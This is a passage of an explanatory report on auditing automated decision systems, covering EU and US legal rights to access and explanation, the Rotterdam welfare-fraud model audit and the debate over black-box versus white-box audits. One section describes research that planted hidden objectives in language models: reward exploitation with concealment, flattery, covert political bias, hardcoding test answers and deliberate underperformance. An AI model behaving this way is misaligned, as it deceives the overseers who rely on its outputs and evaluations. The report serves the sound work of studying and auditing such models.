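| Technical documentation; training, validation and test data | The authority needs them for its task |
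| Source code | A reasoned request; the code is necessary to assess conformity, and tests and checks based on the other material have been exhausted or have proved insufficient |

Source code comes last because firms guard it most closely, but it is not always the most informative item. A neural network's code describes how to multiply and add, while its weights are in a separate file. The Act's provision on source code does not mention the weights, but its rules for notified bodies, which certify some systems before sale, allow access to the trained model and its "relevant parameters" as a last resort. Most systems under Annex III, including those for credit and hiring, do not go to a notified body because their providers assess conformity themselves.

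Data protection authorities already have a wider power. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them obtain all personal data and other information they need for their tasks, and it sets no extra conditions for code or weights. Their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The commissioner in Hesse could have used this power to require SCHUFA to hand over the weights that OQ never saw. The power only helps if the firm has kept the logs and other material.

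### Guidance for banks in the United States

US bank examiners have broad legal powers to inspect a bank's records, but the records they find depend partly on what supervisors have encouraged the bank to document. From 2011, the main guidance was SR 11-7, on managing the risks of models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the other two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

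SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. A scorecard is probably a model because the lender uses statistics to set the points, even though calculating a score takes only addition. A rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 36 percent of income is probably not a model.

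A footnote in SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management practices to determine suitable controls for such systems. This is odd from an auditor's point of view, because the guidance covers loan scorecards, whose steps anyone can check by hand, but not language models, whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached the same decision. A bank that uses a language model for lending must still follow credit law, since the exclusion applies only to SR 26-2.

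For the models it covers, SR 26-2 recommends checking whether the design is sound, comparing outputs with later outcomes, and monitoring performance. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. Such a review can reveal that a scorecard predicts default badly. The brief passage on documentation gives examples such as tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, but they don't include recording the steps of individual decisions.

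When a bank buys a model, the guidance accepts that the seller may withhold the code, the data or the method. The bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should compare its predictions with real outcomes. This comparison requires no access to the inside of the model, so the bank can make it even if the seller withholds those details. It measures how well the model works across thousands of loans, but doesn't explain the decision on any particular loan.

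The SR 26-2 guidance sets no enforceable standards. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

Canada takes a broader approach. Its financial supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline explicitly treats AI and machine-learning methods as models. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions of every size from May 2027, though OSFI expects them to adjust their efforts to the risk.

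### A refusal over ten euros a month

The leading European case on explaining a decision is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a contract of 10 euros a month to a woman, referred to as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court held that this did not allow her to understand how the score came about.

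An invented example shows why disclosing "equal weighting" was not enough. Suppose a score is the average of three values from 0 to 100, one each for age, address and sex. An applicant who gets 90, 30 and 60 has a score of 60. She knows from "equal weighting" that each value counts for a third, but any three values that add up to 180 would give the same score. Without the values, she can't tell that her address lowered her score.

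CK had won, but she got nothing. The agency provided no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, this time in the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court had to determine exactly what the agency owed her, and appointed an expert. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that the agency had processed into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
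- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals determine whether an error matters. If everyone between 25 and 34 gets 90 points for age, recording a 28-year-old as 30 doesn't change the score, but recording a 34-year-old as 35 might.

With these four items, CK could have recalculated her score, as one can with any additive scorecard. But she would not have known whether the agency had used this formula. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the formula was genuine, it should reproduce those scores too.

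The score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment it sent to the phone company led the company to refuse her a contract for 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she had received was factually wrong. Even an accurate explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal, because the refusal was based on a different result.

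### Neither the formula nor all the steps

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in February 2022, and the Court ruled three years later. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

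Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a firm does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that recorded every step and sent the complete log to a refused applicant would still have failed to explain the decision.

A formula can still be useful, since the court objected to the "mere" communication of a "complex" one. A one-page table of points, with the applicant's own points marked, might well be concise and intelligible. The expert's list would be close to that if the agency's model was simple. For a neural network, the same four items would include a formula with millions of terms.

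Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could instead find a counterfactual sufficient, with the agency telling CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This also works for complex models, because a firm can change the person's income or address and run the model again without understanding how it works. The firm needs the version that made the decision, so if it does not keep old versions, it may be unable to explain old decisions. The judgment adds that a system's complexity is no excuse for failing to explain it.

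The judgment does not specify which variations the firm should mention, so a lender could still cite payment history in every letter and leave out district, as in the earlier example. But the court also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used. The lender would at least have to tell an applicant that her address counted, and she could then ask how much.

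The words "actually applied" address CK's other problem. If the agency created a separate profile for the phone company, she has a right to see it. If the two results differed because the agency calculated them differently, it has to explain the difference. A firm can't meet its duty by giving a plausible account of a calculation it didn't use for the decision.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to check its accuracy. The ruling grants a right to an explanation of the real procedure and a separate right to check one's personal data, but no explicit right to everything needed to test the explanation. The expert considered other people's scores necessary for such a test, but those scores are personal data too. The practical way to check the explanation is therefore through an authority or a court.

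### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case. A firm that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must instead give it to the competent authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. Protecting secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information.

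SCHUFA told OQ that the weights were secret, and she had no way to test that claim. Under the later judgment, an agency in that position must give the weights to the authority or the court, which can also examine whether they are really secret. This connects the duty to show with the duty to explain, because someone independent can compare the weights with the explanation the applicant received, even if she never sees the weights herself.

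The procedure depends on the authority having staff who can recalculate a score or rerun a model. The applicant has to trust a comparison that she can't repeat. The Vienna court had asked what rights she should have if only the authority sees the material. The judgment doesn't list any such rights and leaves the extent of her access to be decided in the balancing.

The procedure can also be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, which the Vienna court then still had to apply. An agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence long before the ruling.

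### Other rights to an explanation

The GDPR right that CK relied on applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing. Other laws use different triggers and give people different things:

| Rule | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the data processing | Those based solely on automated processing that significantly affect the person | The procedure and principles actually applied |
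| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems under Annex III, with significant effects that the person considers harmful | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| French administrative law | The public body | Individual decisions based on an algorithm | The data, the parameters and their weighting, and the operations performed |
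| US Regulation B | The lender | Refusals of credit and other adverse decisions | The specific principal reasons |

Article 86 of the AI Act can require an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers an AI system's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR right does not apply. Under Article 86, the bank would still have to explain what part the system played. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It also does not define the "main elements" of a decision that must be explained, so a bank might mention the recommendation and the applicant's income but omit the score that led to the recommendation.

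The obligation falls on the deployer, who may not know why the system produced its output. A bank that buys a credit score from an agency can say that the score was low and that the bank relied on it, but only the agency can say why it was low. The court in CK's case dealt with the agency directly, which is one reason the GDPR right may remain more useful for credit scores.

French administrative law requires more disclosure of the calculation itself. Under a 2016 statute and a 2017 decree, anyone subject to an algorithmic decision by a public body can ask how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it used and how it weighted them in that person's case, and which operations it carried out. This list is close to the Vienna expert's. The answer has to be intelligible, so a public body can't simply send its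 source code.

Such a rule suits systems that apply a fixed formula, such as one that ranks applicants for social housing by income, family size and time on the waiting list. A family that receives 30 points for its size and 12 for its wait can check both numbers and see what the other criteria contributed. For a neural network, "the parameters and their weighting" would be an unreadable file. In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council dealt with part of this problem by ruling that public bodies may not base individual decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without human control and validation. Whoever runs an algorithm must be able to explain in detail to the person affected how it processed their case. If the system's working principles can't be disclosed because of certain state secrets, such as national defence secrets, a public body may not use the algorithm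 as the only basis for a decision.

The French rule restricts which systems the state may use, whereas the Court of Justice starts from the system a firm has chosen and asks for the best available explanation. The stricter French approach is easier to justify for public bodies, because people can't apply for benefits elsewhere. It also helps auditors more, since a system that meets the rule has steps they can check.

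In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. But an applicant can receive an accurate list of reasons without learning the formula, any of the weights or what would have changed the result.

The CFPB published two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it said that lenders may not just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation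 B, and the bureau's April 2026 rule left it in place. Regulation B contains no exception for opaque models.

Another US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Disclosure of the score was a decisive issue in CK's case. Under a similar rule, the phone company would have had to tell her the score behind its refusal, and she would have seen at once that it was not the favourable one Dun & Bradstreet had shown her.

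## What auditors can establish, and how much access they need

An authority may have the right to a firm's logs, documentation and sometimes source code, but what it should request depends on what it wants to know. Some questions can be answered from inputs and outputs alone, while others require a record of the intermediate steps.

| Audit question | Evidence | Role of intermediate artifacts |
|---|---|---|
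| Did the system apply the stated rule? | The rule in force that day, with the recorded inputs and outputs | Necessary if the rule is about a step; otherwise they help to locate an error |
| What happened in this incident? | A log with times and versions, plus evidence from outside the system | Necessary |
| Does the system treat groups differently? | Outputs for many people, and the group each person belongs to | Unnecessary for finding a difference, but they may help to explain it |
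| Would another input have changed the result? | The same version of the system, run again with that input | Unnecessary |
| Has the system drifted? | Outputs for the same test cases on different dates, and later outcomes | Unnecessary for detecting drift, but they may help to trace its cause |

As with the earlier scorecards, auditors can recalculate the totals to check whether a lender followed its table of points, and the recorded points for each characteristic help them locate any error. But a rule can also cover the steps themselves. For example, a bank might tell its AI agent to check for an insolvency before buying a credit score. A refusal looks the same whichever the agent did first, so auditors need the log to tell whether it followed the instruction.

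Investigating an incident usually requires access to the intermediate steps, because one output can have several causes. The car in Tempe, for example, slowed down for a planned turn and not for the woman. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, favour testing systems from the outside, but they accept that such tests may not reveal whether a model made a mistake in a specific case. A language model's steps include its written reasoning, which is useful evidence even though it does not always reflect how the model reached its output. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of OpenAI's agents in which outside investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning.

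Drift is easy to confuse with a change in the people who apply. Suppose a lender's refusal rate rises from 20 to 28 percent in a year. An auditor can check for drift by running the same 1,000 old applications through the system every month. If it still refuses the same 200, the system has not changed and the applicants probably have. If it now refuses 280, someone has changed the model or something it depends on. To judge whether the refusals are justified, the auditor also needs to know how many approved borrowers later defaulted.

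### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. The model turned 315 facts about each person into a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and went into other people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

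Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom and WIRED magazine audited the model. Lighthouse's reporters had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how the city gave the journalists material in stages over nearly two years. The city first sent the code for training the model, a list of the variables with their relative importance, its own evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. The journalists could not use these to calculate anybody's score. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* explains that training code is not enough because one program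 computes a model from past cases and a second program applies the finished model to new people. The journalists had only the first program. The city handed over the trained model later, when it faced a possible court case.

Rotterdam refused to give the journalists the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts also contained the data behind them, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. It covered 12,707 people the city had investigated. The city confirmed the mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. They never received the labels showing which of these people had broken the rules.

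The journalists treated the top tenth of scores in this data as high-risk and ran two tests. The first compared the scores of different groups of real people, such as men and women. For the second, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both, so any difference in the scores came from gender. Where traits depend on each other, they changed them together, so that nobody had two children without being a parent.

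| Trait | Comparison of real people | Comparison of altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to score high | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Is a parent | 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall | 1.09 times as common, with one child |
| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

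Parents scored high mostly because of other things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship, and parenthood alone had little effect. The comparison of real people understated how much being a woman raised the score, because women in the data also had traits that lowered it. When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score high.

The model had no variable for ethnicity, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, about 2.2 times as many people scored high as when everyone had good Dutch.

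The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, shows how such traits add up for one invented person. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam is number 16,815 on the list of 30,000, where higher numbers mean higher risk and anyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. If the person is a woman instead, she moves up 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959, which brings her to 28,717. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, because the model consists of 500 decision trees that combine traits. For example, having children might affect a tree's result only if the person is a woman.

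### What outputs alone would have missed

The risk score, an intermediate value between a person's file and an investigation, made the audit possible. The journalists could hardly have tested the model using only the list of people the city investigated, because that list mixed people the model had flagged with people chosen at random and whole categories, such as all men in one postcode area. The people on the list couldn't have helped, since auditors had found in 2021 that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, Pulitzer Center reports.

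The journalists did not need to look inside the model to get the scores, however. With the data in hand, they could have produced every number in the table by sending files to the city and receiving scores back. Other findings came from the documents and the data itself:

- The variable for a caseworker's general comments recorded only whether there was a comment. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" both became a 1.
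- Caseworkers' subjective assessments supplied 54 of the 315 variables.
- About half of the people had the language code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.
- The data included only 52 people under 27, although a representative sample would have had about 880.

Youth raised the score more than any other trait. An auditor who could only query the model would have discovered this, but not how few people the model had learned it from.

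The audit does not show whether the model was wrong about the groups it scored highly. If young people do break the rules more often, a model built to detect rule-breaking should give them higher scores. The journalists could not check this without the missing labels. Some of their altered profiles may also have been implausible, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. Because the city retrained the model every year, the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

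Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection at predicting violations. Random checks in the city found a violation in about 21 percent of cases, so the model's rate might have been around 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the city's accuracy charts, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if these figures are right. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings about bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model.

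### The dispute over access

Few outside auditors get as much access as the journalists got in Rotterdam, and researchers disagree about how much auditors should generally get. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send the system inputs and see its outputs. They compare this with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights. None of these determines how the system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, so an auditor can run the same test on several firms' models and repeat it after an update.

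Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical method for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. Suppose the law allows a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups to differ by at most η. One can define

g = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η

and the tool complies if g ≤ 0. The auditor can start by presuming either that the tool complies or that it doesn't, and keeps this presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The choice therefore decides who has the burden of proof.

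For example, suppose η is 5 percentage points, and the records cover 400 applicants from each group. The tool selected 30 percent of one group and 22 percent of the other, a gap of 8 points. With so few applicants, the tool's true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 14 points (a 95 percent confidence interval). An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the tool because the true gap could be below 5 points, while one who presumes non-compliance would fail it because the gap could also be above 5. With 4,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the range narrows to between 6 and 10 points, and the tool fails under either presumption.

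If an auditor presumes compliance, a firm with a biased tool therefore benefits from providing little data. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data on past applicants to be "statistically significant", but they do not specify what the auditor should presume or what period the data must cover. More data will not help an auditor who presumes compliance confirm that a compliant tool complies, because such a test can only reject its starting assumption. With black-box access, the auditor can create more test cases instead of depending on the firm's records, but the invented applicants must resemble real ones.

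Cen and Alur do not claim that black-box access is always sufficient, since it doesn't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave "reactions" to a post five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts in people's news feeds. Its data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen that weight could have asked Facebook to justify it sooner.

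Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a thousand passed tests do not rule out a failure on the next one. With white-box access to the model's internals, an auditor can search for failures more systematically using gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The auditor can also train the model briefly on new examples to see whether harmful abilities the developer suppressed come back.

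In one of their examples, an auditor suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With access to the values the chatbot computes internally, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers, although a better classifier might have succeeded. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to show that the chatbot uses the information.

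Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the documentation, code, training data and developer's own test results. The Rotterdam audit supports this part of their case especially well, because the journalists found the comment variable and the 52 young people in such material. But access to documentation helps little if nobody has written it, and Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry often regard documenting AI development as time-consuming and optional.

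The two papers differ mainly on how much access should be normal. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot design a separate procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. Cen and Alur are probably right that queries can answer much of what auditors ask about groups and altered inputs. However, they also write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the auditor queries the same system that customers use and that system does not treat test cases differently. They list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

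### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by hiding an objective in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

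Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, audited 56 models instead of one. Their auditor was an AI agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could start afresh every time. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One version in each pair then received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run was successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

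| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply that the helper model has begun | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
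| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internal values, but they do require more control than a chat window gives. Auditors couldn't use them if a firm offered only its public chat service. Without the helper model, the agent still had the three tools available but did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them.

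White-box tools helped with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 percent with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2 percent with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools were on average slightly worse than chat alone. No tool of either type raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

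These results count against the idea that white-box access is always better, but a more capable agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same tools. The experiment also did not test access to training data or the developer's documents. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, and cite a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. In a real audit, there may be no hidden behaviour to find, and nobody can tell the auditor which of ten guesses is right.

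### When exposure misleads its readers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its large errors. This is a problem for any plan to show loan officers the table of points so that they will notice and overrule bad decisions.

The agents in *AuditBench* had similar difficulties with extra material. When they changed a model's internal values to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, which the agents wasted time investigating. Agents that read summaries of test conversations asked the model only about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. They noticed more often that a model agreed with users who were wrong (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but less often that a model withheld information to protect animals (in 37 runs, compared with 60).

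Accurate evidence did not always help either. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool showed the agents that the model's internal values were related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It may be safer for auditors to write down their own hypotheses and test the system before they read its record, so that the record does not determine where they look.

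### Objections to exposing the steps

Public authorities have typically refused to disclose fraud-detection systems, according to Lighthouse Reports, claiming that disclosure would increase fraud or that they must protect proprietary technology. The worry about fraud is reasonable if people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, if a benefits office is known to investigate everyone who claims more than 50 hours of childcare a week, some people will claim 49. But the Rotterdam model relied most heavily on age, which people cannot change. There are also inputs that people should try to improve. An applicant who pays down a credit card after reading a lender's scorecard gets a better score and is probably also a better risk. An organisation can publish inputs like these and show the ones that are easy to falsify only to auditors. It can also investigate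 some people at random, as Rotterdam did alongside its model, since nobody can avoid a random check by changing their answers.

Firms also fear that rivals will copy their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without receiving a copy of the model. A developer can give them a remote interface that does not release the weights, or a mock model for developing tests that the developer then runs on the real one. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. In the EU, the trade-secret rule described earlier lets an authority or court see the material first. Some requests could still allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure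 for developers to contest such requests.

Limiting auditors to black-box access does not always protect a secret. Suppose a scorecard has 12 characteristics with five categories each, and the system returns the total score. An auditor can score one invented applicant, then vary one characteristic at a time, trying each of its other four categories. After 1 + 12 × 4 = 49 queries, the auditor can calculate the score of any possible applicant.

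The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because logs and training data describe real people, including their mental health history in Rotterdam's case. Such data can also leak easily. Rotterdam released its data by accident, when officials thought they were sending only charts. One response is to use artificial data. The journalists generated a data set that resembled the real one, repeated their tests on it, and could share it with others who wanted to check their work. Most results were similar, but in the simple comparison, men were slightly more likely than women to score high in the artificial data and less likely in the real data.

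Rotterdam withheld the labels on privacy grounds, but the journalists did not need them for each individual. For each group, the city could have published how many people the model had rated high-risk and how many of those had broken the rules. The journalists could then have done a basic check of whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, without the city revealing anyone's file. Very small groups, such as the 52 young people, might still need protection, but an auditor with a duty of secrecy could count the cases in them.

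Finally, firms may shape the record to satisfy the auditor. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) describe one version, fairwashing, in which a firm uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change how the system responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. More disclosure helps little if the firm chooses what to disclose. Auditors need to choose their own tests, keep them secret until they run them, and compare the results with the firm's records.

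Rotterdam's code shows why this is necessary even if nobody intends to deceive. It included a script for checking whether the model rated too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status as high-risk. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, which the handbook for data scientists did not mention, but said it had run similar tests. Anyone reading the code could have assumed that the city ran this check. The journalists ran a version of it and found that the model disproportionately flagged several vulnerable groups.
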